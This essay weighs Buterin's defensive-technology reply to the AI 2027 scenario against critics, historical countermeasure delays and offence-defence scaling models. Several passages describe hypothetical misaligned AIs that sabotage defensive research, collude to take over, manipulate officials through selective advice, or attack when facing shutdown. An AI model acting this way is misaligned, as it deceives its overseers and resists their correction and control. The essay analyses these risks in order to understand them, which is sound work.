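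*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, July 2025) argues that in the scenario, the leading AI's capabilities grow rapidly while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, Buterin writes, the second-strongest can install some sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

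He admits that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but he argues that nobody should assume miraculous technology for one side only. This is a fair criticism of a scenario that does so, but it doesn't show that defenders would keep up if research sped up greatly and construction did not.

The order of events in *AI 2027* also weakens Buterin's argument, which relies on cheap manufacturing. December 2027 is probably the last month when humans could have kept control, but the new factories don't reach a million robots a month until the end of 2028, when misaligned AIs are already running them.

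### The arithmetic of airborne disease

Buterin would clean indoor air with filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light, and strengthen people's immune systems. He would also use automatic tests that tell people within hours that they are infected. PCR tests, the usual kind for detecting a virus, find only known genetic sequences, so he also wants sensors that can detect unknown viruses in the environment.

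A disease's basic reproduction number is how many people one infected person infects, on average, when nobody is immune. Buterin guesses that cleaner air could reduce this number by a factor of 4, fast isolation by 3 and better immunity by 1.5. Together they give

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, with a reproduction number of about 12 to 18. Dividing that by 18 gives about 0.67 to 1. An outbreak shrinks when the number is below 1 and holds steady at exactly 1, so Buterin's claim that even measles would stop spreading holds except at the top of the range.

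The multiplication assumes that each measure reaches all transmission. Suppose cleaner air reduces transmission by a factor k wherever somebody has installed it, and a share c of all transmission happens in those places. The overall reduction is then

1 / (1 − c + c/k).

If only half of transmission happens where the air is clean, the factor of 4 becomes 1.6 and the product falls from 18 to 7.2. Measles with a reproduction number of 18 would still spread, and each infected person would infect 2.5 others on average. Even perfect filters in the places with clean air would only raise the 1.6 to 2, because the untreated places limit the benefit, much as fixed-time steps limit the benefit of faster research. To stop measles with a reproduction number of 12, the places with clean air would have to account for about 83% of transmission, rising to all of it for a reproduction number of 18.

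The other two measures also have gaps. If each of the three reached a random half of transmission, the total reduction would be only about 2.9.

Partial coverage would still help. A 7.2-fold reduction in transmission would stop any disease with a reproduction number below 7.2. It would also slow measles by cutting its reproduction number from 18 to 2.5, so that one case would lead to about 16 new ones in the third round of infection instead of about 5,800. Slower spread would give Buterin's sensors more time to detect a quiet weapon before it reached most of the world.

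An attacker could choose a different weapon, though. Buterin says his biological arguments do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules). He thinks neither could produce the sudden, complete victory described in *AI 2027*. Viliam, a LessWrong commenter on Buterin's essay, suggested that an AI could design a virus to get past the filters it had sold, and poison the water at the same time.

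### Software and persuasion

Buterin expects defenders to win eventually in software. He accepts that a superintelligent tool for finding flaws would do great damage if only attackers had it, but once everyone has it, developers can run it on every new version of their code and fix what it finds before release. Bitcoinist, another cryptocurrency news site, reports that he also wants secure hardware, sandboxing (confining a program so a break-in does not spread) and formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification).

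Buterin's evidence is thin. He relies on a trend in flaws per thousand lines of code, which comes from a survey by an AI research tool and assumes top-quality security methods. Most software does not meet that standard, and the React case shows how long owners can leave a finished patch uninstalled. Buterin expects flaws to remain in unimportant software and in programs whose correct behavior is hard to specify. He thinks neither exception covers the systems that keep people alive, but a hospital's drug dispenser is both vital and hard to specify.

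He admits he is more optimistic than most security experts. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies cannot write secure code, superintelligence must be much weaker than *AI 2027* assumes. That is a good point, provided some of the copies work for the defenders.

Against persuasion, Buterin proposes a less centralised internet and a personal AI that runs on its user's device and is loyal to them. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on a person's phone. A super-persuasive AI would then face a human advised by an only slightly weaker AI. He doubts that everyone would have such an adviser in time, but thinks it might be enough if politicians, civil servants and key company staff did.

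The persuasion in *AI 2027* would be hard for such an adviser to catch. OpenBrain's AI mostly does ordinary lobbying and gives officials excellent advice, while playing down arguments against its own interests. A scam usually contains a false claim that a checker can flag, but mostly good advice may not contain one.

### The conditions for a defence to hold

Buterin says these measures will succeed only if three conditions hold. Local authorities, human or AI, that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all their defences at once. And it must not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to build defences. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on what governments choose over the next few years.

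Even then, he does not expect a clean victory for humans. But he argues that an AI already in a powerful position would have a strong reason not to attack if the attack would probably fail at least in part.

Whether deterrence works depends on what the AI stands to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it values total control at 100, its present position at 80 and a failed attack at zero. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 80%. If humans are about to shut it down and its present position is worth only 10, it gains by attacking at any chance above 10%. Deterrence therefore works worst when people have discovered that an AI is misaligned and are trying to remove it.

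Deterrence may also just delay an attack. In *AI 2027*, the AI Consensus-1 waits unusually long before it turns on humanity, because waiting makes it stronger. Better defences would make it wait longer, but people would benefit only if they used the extra time better than the AI did.

### Who would build the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on LessWrong with comments. He agreed that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, and that an aligned AI could foil any particular attack with enough preparation. But he thought that by 2028 the leading companies would have bought up, joined or crushed their competitors. He also thought the wonderful inventions would all come from misaligned AIs, which would sabotage any that got in the way of their long-term plans.

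Abram Demski made a similar objection in the same discussion. If the best AIs are all in one coalition, they could fail to produce a defence that would block their takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Tom Davidson was more hopeful that human experts could catch such sabotage by comparing the AI's ideas for defence with their own. Demski also thought that a superintelligent AI's real plan would probably be better than any that people can think of, so answering the plan in *AI 2027* proves little.

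Aligned AIs outside the coalition would be weaker. Kokotajlo asked where officials would get an adviser only slightly less capable than OpenBrain's system. In his scenario, the Chinese company comes closest, but its AI is also misaligned, and American leaders would have no reason to trust it. Academics or small companies might eventually build a human-level aligned AI, but too late to matter. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario and predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the protective tools before OpenBrain's AIs start undermining them.

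Kokotajlo accepted that Buterin's preconditions might prevent a sudden, total defeat, but he denied that they would prevent Consensus-1 from winning a war. France might have a power grid that no AI could hack, but it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones from both the United States and China.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, doubted that people build defences in advance even when they can. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. He had not yet read Buterin's essay, and one missing product is weak evidence. But his question is about whether people are willing to build defences, and faster research does not make them more willing.

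### How many independent systems

Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead" of everyone else. His argument for defence assumes several capable systems near the frontier, at least one of them on the defenders' side. *AI 2027* places OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind it and the Chinese company about two months behind. So the scenario contains a strong second AI, but humans can't trust it.

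Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead would probably be too large for defenders to overcome. At one point in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. At that rate, six months would bring 26 years of progress, though in the scenario, those methods are expected to reach their limits soon. Davidson replied that a six-month lead seems fine if taking over the world and installing defences both take years. The estimates differ mainly because Kokotajlo's depends on the speed of research and Davidson's on the speed of construction.

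Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the acceleration and at least one of them had an aligned AI. But he expected the extra work of alignment to set a company back by more than three months.

The number of companies matters less if their AIs all fail in the same way. Demski pointed out that even hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. In an illustrative case, each system has a 30% chance of being aligned, independently of the others.

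| Systems near the frontier | Chance that at least one is aligned | Chance that at least one is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 51% | 91% |
| 4 | 76% | 99% |

If the systems are so alike that they all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one is aligned stays at 30% no matter how many there are. If they are independent, defenders are more likely to have an aligned system on their side, but they are almost certain to face a misaligned one as well.

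The AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), explores this condition. Two American companies start only a month behind OpenBrain, and one of them builds an aligned AI called Elara-3. OpenBrain's misaligned AI escapes and joins forces with the misaligned Chinese AI. The two AIs put their chance of a takeover at only 10%, so after provoking a conflict they make a deal. Humanity survives and keeps the Earth, but the misaligned AIs get three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

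That is a far better ending than extinction, but the scenario changes more than the number of companies. It also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government more competent, and Kokotajlo found its events a little too optimistic. The companies also consolidate. Two merge in October 2027, and the next month the president has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to the combined firm. According to the scenario, the effect of having more varied AIs is uncertain. An aligned AI has the truth and human support on its side, but a misaligned one can cause harm freely and without asking permission.

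If every system is misaligned, defenders have to hope that the AIs turn against each other. Lukas Finnveden, also commenting in the LessWrong discussion, thought they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they won. GideonF suggested that one of them might prefer to help humans in return for 80% of the future's resources instead of sharing with its rivals. Thane Ruthenis answered that humans could not enforce such a bargain against a superintelligence. Davidson thought humans had some advantage in making deals, because they can use courts and laws that they intend to keep.

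### Agreement about time

Buterin and Kokotajlo agree about more than this argument suggests. Both oppose relying on one dominant AI, and both think treating open-weight models as simply bad is risky. They differ over whether to "armor the sheep" or "hunt down all the wolves", in Buterin's words. Buterin prefers to make potential victims harder to hurt, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system. Kokotajlo also prefers this where it is feasible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they cannot put everyone in body armour. For superintelligence, he thinks the most powerful systems must themselves be aligned.

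Buterin does not use faster defence as an argument for faster AI either. He writes that superintelligence would be less risky in 10 years than in three, and less risky still in 30. In January 2025 he proposed a "soft pause" built into computer hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% (ChainCatcher, 2025, *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"*). Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines would leave more room for protective technology. On a Lawfare podcast, he has since discussed a scenario in which the United States and China avoid a race by being very open about their AI research.

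Buterin favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware, since some of the technology that would secure computers could also help verify compliance. He warns that military and related groups, which he considers the main source of risk, would push hard for an exemption. If they got one, only they would continue to advance AI, which he thinks could make the danger worse.

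## How long defenders took in past cases

Optimists and pessimists about defence both appeal to history, usually without dates. Cotra's example of police eventually getting cars doesn't show how long they took or what robbers did in the meantime. Comparing cases requires knowing when a technology first did serious harm, when someone had a working countermeasure, when most of the people at risk had it, and how much damage attackers did before then.

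The word "serious" matters because defenders often learn nothing from weak early attacks. On 27 October 1914, German troops fired tear gas shells at British troops near Neuve-Chapelle. The historian Tim Cook writes in *Through Clouded Eyes* that the British found out it had been a gas attack only when they read about it after the war.

### Getaway cars and police radio

On 21 December 1911, a group of French anarchists robbed the Société Générale bank in Paris and escaped in a limousine they had stolen a week earlier. The Connexion's *The first ever getaway car was French* calls this the first criminal use of a getaway car, and Méric's *The Bonnot Gang's First Crime* (1926) gives the same date. The gang had cars and repeating rifles, which the police lacked. But the police killed its best-known member, Jules Bonnot, the following spring, and the gang was gone by the end of 1912. Ordinary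 detective work and large numbers of armed men defeated the gang long before anyone had a general way to stop robbers with cars.

In Detroit, police and criminals both took to the car early in the twentieth century, according to a historical marker recorded by Michigan DNR (2007), and this left the police looking for a new advantage. A patrol car already on the road is of little use if nobody can tell its crew about a robbery. In 1921 the Detroit police began experimenting with radios in patrol cars, sharing a frequency with a commercial station and interrupting its programmes to send out patrols.

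The idea was right, but it took seven more years to work well. Radio News (1930) praised Detroit's police commissioner for persisting "through years of poor results". According to APCO International's *Public Safety Grade Communications Radios*, transmitters and receivers drifted off their frequencies, and the US Department of Commerce, which then regulated radio, did not support the concept. Detroit began broadcasting on its own frequency on 7 April 1928. American Car Historian's *First “Radio-ized” Fleet of Police Cars* cites newspapers that say Berkeley, California, was first, three months earlier. Both dates are just over 16 years after the Paris robbery.

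These early sets only received, so a crew could not answer or ask for help. The police in Victoria, Australia, had a two-way set in 1923, but it filled the back seat. Regular two-way service began in Bayonne, New Jersey, in March 1933, according to BK Technologies' *The Origin of Two-Way Police Radio Communication*. By its own account, Motorola Solutions sold its first complete two-way system to a police department in 1940, at about a quarter of its competitors' price. Robbers with cars did a good deal of harm over those three decades, though I know of no reliable total. They never threatened the survival of a city or a state.

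### Gas and the masks of 1915 to 1918

In the First World War, defenders responded to new gases within months, and sometimes within days. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released 160 tons of chlorine from 5,730 cylinders. Two French divisions broke, leaving a 1.5-kilometre gap in the Allied line. Spies and prisoners had warned the Allies that a gas attack was coming, but their commanders could not imagine one and made no preparations. Major Victor Odlum, a Canadian officer, said he had not had "the faintest idea" what gas was.

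Two days later the Germans gassed the Canadians, whose officers had by then identified the gas as chlorine. The officers told their men to urinate on pieces of cloth and breathe through them, and those who did generally survived. Lord Kitchener, the war secretary, appealed to the women of Britain to sew cotton pads, and they made 30,000 in the first 36 hours. Scientific American's *Defense against Poison Gas, 1915* traces the design to earlier use in the chemical industry and on naval ships, whose batteries could leak chlorine. British troops received the pads on 3 May, after two more gas attacks. The pads dried out or became waterlogged, and some men tied them over their mouths but left their noses uncovered.

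The idea for a better mask came from German gas troops, whom a Canadian sergeant had seen wearing what looked like flour bags over their heads. Cluny Macpherson, a medical officer from Newfoundland, turned the idea into the Hypo helmet, a bag soaked in chemicals that neutralised chlorine. By 6 July, 11 weeks after the first attack, every soldier in the British Expeditionary Force had one. This fits Tabarrok's suggestion that attackers have to be defenders too, since the Germans could not use gas without protecting themselves from it.

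The British were also lucky with the weather. After 24 May the wind blew mostly towards the German lines, and the Germans released no more gas clouds on the Western Front until December. They moved their gas troops east instead and killed thousands of Russians, many of whom had no masks. The 11-week delay is therefore only the British figure, and the Russian one would be longer.

Phosgene, the next gas, was about eight times as deadly as chlorine and almost invisible. This time the British had protection before they were attacked. The Russians warned them about the gas, and British chemists added a neutralising chemical to a new model, the P helmet, which troops received in November 1915. The Germans used phosgene against the British on 19 December, and 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* also reports that the helmet arrived in time. The attack still caused over a thousand casualties, most of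 them men who had put their helmets on too slowly, taken them off too soon or torn them off in panic. The British had the helmets about a month before the attack but had not used that time to train everyone.

The Germans then exploited the same weakness. On 27 April 1916 they sent a light cloud of chlorine, waited a few minutes for men to relax, and released a much thicker one. Some Canadians had already thrown their helmets away. British units to the north had 1,260 casualties, of whom 338 died.

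The first really good mask, the small box respirator, drew air through a container of charcoal and chemicals and protected the lungs almost completely. British units received it between August and December 1916, 16 to 20 months after the gas attack at Ypres. On the night of 12 July 1917 the Germans introduced mustard gas, which also burns the skin. Masks could not prevent the burns, and the armies still had no full protection against the gas when the war ended 16 months later.

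Cook thinks Britain would undoubtedly have lost the war without masks, but he rejects the idea that they reduced gas to a nuisance. Masks cut a soldier's fighting efficiency by an estimated half, and gas caused over a million casualties over the whole war. By 1918, between 20% and 40% of all shells contained gas. The defenders avoided the worst outcome, but attacks became more common, so whether they "caught up" depends on what counts as success.

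### Bombers and radar

On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, the leader of Britain's Conservative Party, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". The history blog Airminded (2007) has transcribed his argument. Baldwin asked his listeners to imagine 100 cubic miles of cloud and fog and work out how many aircraft a defender would need to have much chance of catching a few bombers in it. A patch of sky five miles square and 20,000 feet high holds nearly that much air, and defending a large town meant covering many such patches. Baldwin concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own.

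The arithmetic was reasonable for defenders who had to search the sky by eye, but radar made that search unnecessary. According to the UK Solar System Data Centre's *1935*, the physicist Robert Watson-Watt drafted a memo on detecting aircraft by radio on 12 February 1935 and successfully tested the idea two weeks later, on 26 February, using a BBC transmitter at Daventry and an aircraft on a pre-arranged course.

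Turning radar into a defence took Britain about four years. According to Historic England's *Chain Home Transmitter Tower, former RAF Stenigot* (1997), the Air Ministry had bought a research centre at Bawdsey in Suffolk by the summer of 1936, and in August 1937 it commissioned the full Chain Home network of stations along the south and east coasts. It chose the Stenigot site in Lincolnshire that September, began work in 1938 and had the station running in February 1939. A standard station had four 360-foot steel towers and four 240-foot timber ones. To save time, the engineers used existing parts. The result was crude even for its day, but it could detect high-flying aircraft more than 100 miles away. Britain had 20 stations by 1939, according to Bawdsey Radar (2024), and 21 by the Battle of Britain in the summer of 1940.

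The radar stations would have achieved little without an organisation to use them. Hugh Dowding, who ran Fighter Command from 1936, combined radar with volunteer observers, telephones and maps so that fighters could meet bombers before they reached their targets. Haynes, a publisher of technical histories, puts typical interception rates at 30% in the Battle of France, where the RAF had no such system. By the end of the Battle of Britain, rates above 90% were not uncommon. The two battles differed in other ways, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to radar.

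The first chain also had gaps. It missed low-flying aircraft, so the RAF added a second set of stations in 1940 to detect them. It also could not guide a fighter close enough to a bomber at night. When the Germans switched mainly to night raids that autumn, Baldwin's prediction came true for several months. *Blitz WW2*, a magazine account of the raids, reports that British guns shot down ten aircraft in December 1940 and fighters shot down four. In April 1941, when night fighters carried their own radar, the defenders shot down 75. History Revealed's *Your guide to the Blitz, plus 9 places affected by the bombings* also describes much better defences by May. By then the raids had killed more than 40,000 civilians, and Hitler was already planning to send his bombers elsewhere.

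Bombing raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. The delay was more than 20 years counting from those raids, but four years counting from Watson-Watt's memo. The four-year figure is a better guide to how fast defenders can work, while the longer one better reflects how long they may wait before they begin.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of deaths by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. More than 80 years later, no country has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. In 1975 the United States opened a site in North Dakota designed to shoot down incoming missiles, but shut it within months.

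Governments relied on deterrence instead, which is close to Baldwin's advice about bombers. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and from then on each side could expect retaliation. Governments also tried to control nuclear materials. Most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in March 1970, almost 25 years after Hiroshima.

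Neither measure stops a bomb already launched. Both depend on the attacker having something to lose and the ingredients being hard to make, which might not be true of another technology. The case is therefore poor evidence that a counter always turns up, but it does show that a world without one can last for decades.

### Computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. The first to spread widely across the internet, written by a graduate student named Robert Morris, appeared on the evening of 2 November 1988. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and research centres. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, gives the timeline. The first reports came in at 9 p.m. Eastern time, and by early morning thousands of machines were running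 slowly or not at all. Programmers at Berkeley posted a patch for one of the two flaws the worm exploited on the morning of 3 November and had patches for both by late that night. By the evening of 4 November, most sites were clear of the worm.

The damage is uncertain. Somebody arrived at the usual figure of 6,000 infected computers by taking an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and applying that share to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 more likely and put the losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm destroyed no files because its author chose not to make it do so, but experts told GAO that with a few changes it could have erased files, or altered them unnoticed for weeks.

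Defenders worked fast but in confusion. Nobody knew whom to tell, and sites that disconnected to escape the worm also cut themselves off from news of the patches. A meeting on 8 November recommended a central place for reporting problems and finding solutions (Castro, *Recommendations from the 8 November 1988 Post Mortem of the Virus Propagation*). Within about a week, the Pentagon's research agency set one up, the Computer Emergency Response Team. It had five staff at Carnegie Mellon University, more than 100 specialists on call and no power to compel anyone to act. The Department of Energy opened its own centre on 1 February 1989, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which hosted it.

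The new team could not solve the problem of getting patches installed. More than a month after the worm, several software makers had reportedly not supplied patches for the two flaws. One company told GAO that it needed about 12 versions of each patch, and that sending a patch to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. In November and December, intruders broke into several sites through another flaw, even though Berkeley had sent out a patch for it in October. At one site, staff had patched many computers but not the one the intruders found. Owners of unpatched React websites had much the same trouble in 2025.

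Microsoft faced the problem on a far larger scale. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 350,000 servers in a day, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to put security ahead of new features, and the company then halted work on Windows for weeks to train its programmers and review their code. This did not stop the Slammer worm in January 2003 or Blaster that August, both of which used flaws that Microsoft had already patched. In August 2004 Microsoft released a major update to Windows XP that switched on a firewall by default. A firewall blocks unwanted connections from outside, so it could stop a worm like Blaster even on a computer whose owner had installed no other patches. The update came three years after Code Red, even though it required no physical construction.

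### Drones in Ukraine

In most of these cases one side attacked and the other tried to catch up, but in Ukraine both sides attack and defend with much the same machines. During 2023 both armies began using large numbers of small radio-controlled drones carrying explosives, and both tried to jam the link between pilot and drone. When drone builders changed frequencies, each side adjusted its jammers to match. In 2024 Russian units began to fly drones that unwind a long optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the pilot's commands, so a jammer has no radio signal to disrupt. Soldiers fell back on simple protection, such as shotguns and nets over roads.

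Soldiers and officials often say that a new frequency or guidance method stays useful for a few weeks to a few months. They may exaggerate, since many want to sell equipment or persuade allies to send it. But the speed is plausible, because a unit that loses its drones to jamming knows the same day, and a workshop near the front can change a radio without waiting for a new factory.

Ukraine took longer to find an affordable defense against larger drones. Russia began launching Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukraine in September 2022. Ukraine shot many of them down, but often with missiles that cost far more than the drones. Cheap interceptor drones became available in quantity only in 2025, when Russia was already launching thousands of drones a month. An affordable defense against the whole weapon therefore takes years. People who cite Ukraine as proof of rapid adaptation usually mean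 countermeasures against a single radio frequency, which can arrive in weeks.

### What made some counters quick

At the speed people worked in these cases, Cotra's shortest window of 12 months would have been enough for the 1988 patches, the emergency response team and the Hypo helmet. Two years would also have been enough for the small box respirator, and six years for Microsoft's overhaul and for radar, counting from the memo. Police radio would have taken longer than six years.

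The quickest countermeasures needed little building. Berkeley's programmers could post a patch on a bulletin board, and volunteers could sew a cotton pad at home. Radar needed towers and trained crews along a long stretch of coast, and faster research would have sped up only part of that work. Thirty months passed between the Daventry test and the order for the full chain, and Stenigot took another 17 months from the choice of site to operation. If AI had made the first stage ten times as fast but had not sped up the second, a job of about 48 months would have taken about 21. That estimate overstates the time saved, because the first stage included building the station at Bawdsey.

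But software defenses are not always quick. Microsoft's took three years because the company had to change how thousands of people wrote code, then get the new code onto millions of computers that belonged to others. Unlike an army, which can order every soldier to carry a mask, neither Microsoft nor the emergency response team could order anyone to install a patch, so a firewall that was on by default helped more than another warning.

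An existing organisation helped most when it had both the authority to act and a reason to hurry. The British army already had supply lines that could carry masks to every soldier, but it had no gas service until January 1916, and its training lagged behind its equipment. Dowding had four years to build a system around radar before he needed it. The Detroit police were also an established organisation, but they spent seven years on their radio, and no single robbery was disastrous enough to make the regulator or the manufacturers hurry.

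Defenders also responded faster when attacks were easy to notice. The chlorine at Ypres was obvious, and the 1988 worm slowed computers so much that people noticed within hours. The tear gas of 1914 produced no response because nobody noticed it, and a worm that quietly changed files might also have gone unanswered. Radar is a partial exception, because its designers had no raids to learn from before the war and used their own aircraft as targets instead. Defenders can sometimes get feedback from a rehearsal if they know roughly what the attack will look like.

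Needing scarce materials slowed attackers down but didn't help defenders find a counter sooner. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because controlling uranium and plutonium partly substituted for a defence. Gas required a large chemical industry, and in 1913 Germany made 85% of the world's chemicals. Its leaders thought the Allies were too weak industrially to respond with gas of their own, but the British used chlorine at Loos five months after the German attack at Ypres. Scarcity didn't hold back the Paris gang, who needed only a stolen car, or Morris, who needed only a computer and a network account.

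### What these cases cannot show

People remember these cases because they were dramatic, which makes them a biased sample. History books may leave out threats that defenders dealt with in a week, as well as threats that did moderate harm for 50 years without anyone finding an answer, so the bias could make typical response times seem either longer or shorter than they were. A fairer sample might include every new weapon from one war, even those that failed, and record how long defenders took to respond to each.

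Luck also shortened some of the delays in the table or limited the damage. The wind changed in May 1915, Morris wrote a worm that destroyed nothing, and the Germans moved their bombers away in 1941.

The most serious gap is that the cases include no catastrophe that ended a society's record-keeping. Suppose that 100 societies each face a technology that could destroy them. Whether 90 of them or only ten find a counter in time, the survivors' histories will contain only successes. The success rate in those histories is therefore no guide to how often societies find a counter in time. The delays are more informative, because they at least show how long defenders needed when being late was survivable.

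| Threat | First serious harm | First working counter | Wide deployment | Delay from first harm | Damage meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getaway cars | December 1911 | One-way police radio, 1928 | 1930s | About two decades | Many robberies and killings; no reliable total |
| Chlorine | 22 April 1915 | Wet cloths, 24 April 1915 | Hypo helmet, 6 July 1915 | 11 weeks | Thousands of casualties |
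| Phosgene, British front | 19 December 1915 | P helmet, November 1915 | P helmet before the attack; better mask by December 1916 | None for the first mask; a year for the better one | Over 1,000 casualties in the first attack |
| Mustard gas | July 1917 | Masks, for lungs and eyes only | No full counter by November 1918 | Over 16 months | Hundreds of thousands of soldiers out of action |
| Bombers by day | Raids of 1915–18 | Radar test, February 1935 | 20 stations by 1939 | Over 20 years; four from the test | About 1,400 killed in Britain in 1914–18 |
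| Bombers by night | Autumn 1940 | Night fighters with radar | Spring 1941 | About seven months | Over 40,000 civilians killed in the Blitz |
| Nuclear weapons | August 1945 | No reliable defence | None; deterrence from 1949, treaty in force 1970 | Still open | About 110,000–210,000 killed by the end of 1945 |
| Morris worm | 2 November 1988 | Patches, 3 November 1988 | Most sites clear by 4 November | Two days | $100,000 to $10 million |
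| Windows worms | July 2001 | Patch, a month before the worm | Firewall on by default, August 2004 | Three years | Hundreds of thousands of computers infected |
| Small drones in Ukraine | 2023 | Jammers, 2023 | Partial, and repeatedly out of date | Weeks to months per change | Heavy casualties; no agreed total |
| Shahed drones | September 2022 | Guns and costly missiles, 2022 | Cheap interceptors, 2025 | Nearly three years | Repeated damage to cities and the power grid |

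## What happens to the balance when both sides gain the same tool

Attackers and defenders may get a new AI model at about the same time, much as both armies in Ukraine got small drones. Even if both sides gain equally, the gains may not cancel out. One reason is that some steps take a fixed amount of time, and Garfinkel and Dafoe found another. In their models, when two evenly matched sides both invest more, the extra investment first helps the attacker and later the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

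Garfinkel and Dafoe model the attacker's expected success as F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. This is a contest success function, a term from economics. Success can mean land captured or flaws found. Investment can be measured in dollars, soldiers or the number of flaws a team can discover, so a better tool counts as a bigger investment. To isolate the effect of growth, they keep the ratio between the two sides' investments fixed. If the defender invests R times as much as the attacker, the attacker's expected success is F(D/R, D), and they ask whether it rises or falls as D grows. When R is 1, the two sides invest the same amount.

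The result can change as spending grows, as with a border wall. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful. In 1940 Germany exploited the gap in France's fortifications, the Maginot Line, which did not extend along the Belgian border.

### Soldiers along a border

In the invasion model, an attacker can strike at any of N points along a border. The defender doesn't know which, and so spreads its soldiers evenly. The attacker concentrates its soldiers at as few points as it can, but no more than M of them can usefully fight at one point. Each defender stops B attackers, because defending is easier than attacking. If aᵢ is the number of attackers at point i, the number who break through is the sum over all points of

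max(0, aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N)).

Garfinkel and Dafoe plot this for ten points and B = 2. The table uses their values and assumes, for illustration, that M is 10,000 soldiers.

| Size of each army | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
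| 50,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0 |

The armies are equal in every row. As both grow, the attacker can at first overwhelm more points. Later, the attacker can't fit any more soldiers into each point, while the defender is still filling gaps.

The military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a defender needs a certain number of troops for each stretch of front. In 1991, Stephen Biddle and colleagues published a much more complex model, with several dozen parameters, that has the same rise and fall. Garfinkel and Dafoe also apply the idea to the Normandy landings of 1944, when Allied disinformation made the Germans spread their forces over many possible landing sites. The Germans could have defended all those sites more comfortably if both sides had had far more troops, while the Allies might not have landed enough soldiers to achieve anything if both had had far fewer.

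### Flaws in software

The software model counts zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of them or has a fix. A system contains N flaws, and both sides search for them at random. If both find the same flaw, the defender fixes it and the attacker gains nothing. When A and D are the numbers of flaws each side expects to find, the attacker's expected number of zero-days is

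F(A, D) = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first part is how many flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share that the defender has missed.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. On average, the attacker then knows of 100p(1 − p) flaws that the defender has not found.

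| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Flaws only the attacker knows | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 25 | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |

As the tools improve, the number of flaws known only to the attacker almost triples before it shrinks. If one such flaw is enough for a break-in, the defender is safe only when the tools are extremely good. Even when each side has a 99% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker has a 63% chance of breaking in, the same as when each side's chance of finding a flaw is only 1%.

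Many attacks need more than one flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning the attacker needs only one path to work, but every step on it has to succeed. Stuxnet used four zero-days in Windows. If an attacker needed any four of the 100 flaws, then at p = 0.99 the chance of having enough would be about 2%. Defenders who add layers of protection can therefore benefit from better tools long before they find every flaw.

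### Where growth only helps attackers

For offensive-then-defensive scaling to occur, it is enough that the attacker can exploit gaps at first, that a fully defended point holds, and that the defender can eventually cover every point. Missile defence probably fails the last test. Garfinkel and Dafoe use an existing model in which each interceptor has probability P of hitting its target, and each missile that gets past has probability Q of hitting a ship. With A missiles and D interceptors, the expected number of hits is

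Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

If P is 80% and Q is 100%, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits, and 100 against 100 produce 20. The ship's crew can't solve this by launching many more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might do better because they can hover around a target and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain. They leave attacks with pathogens to later work, so we can't assume that biology follows the same pattern as software.

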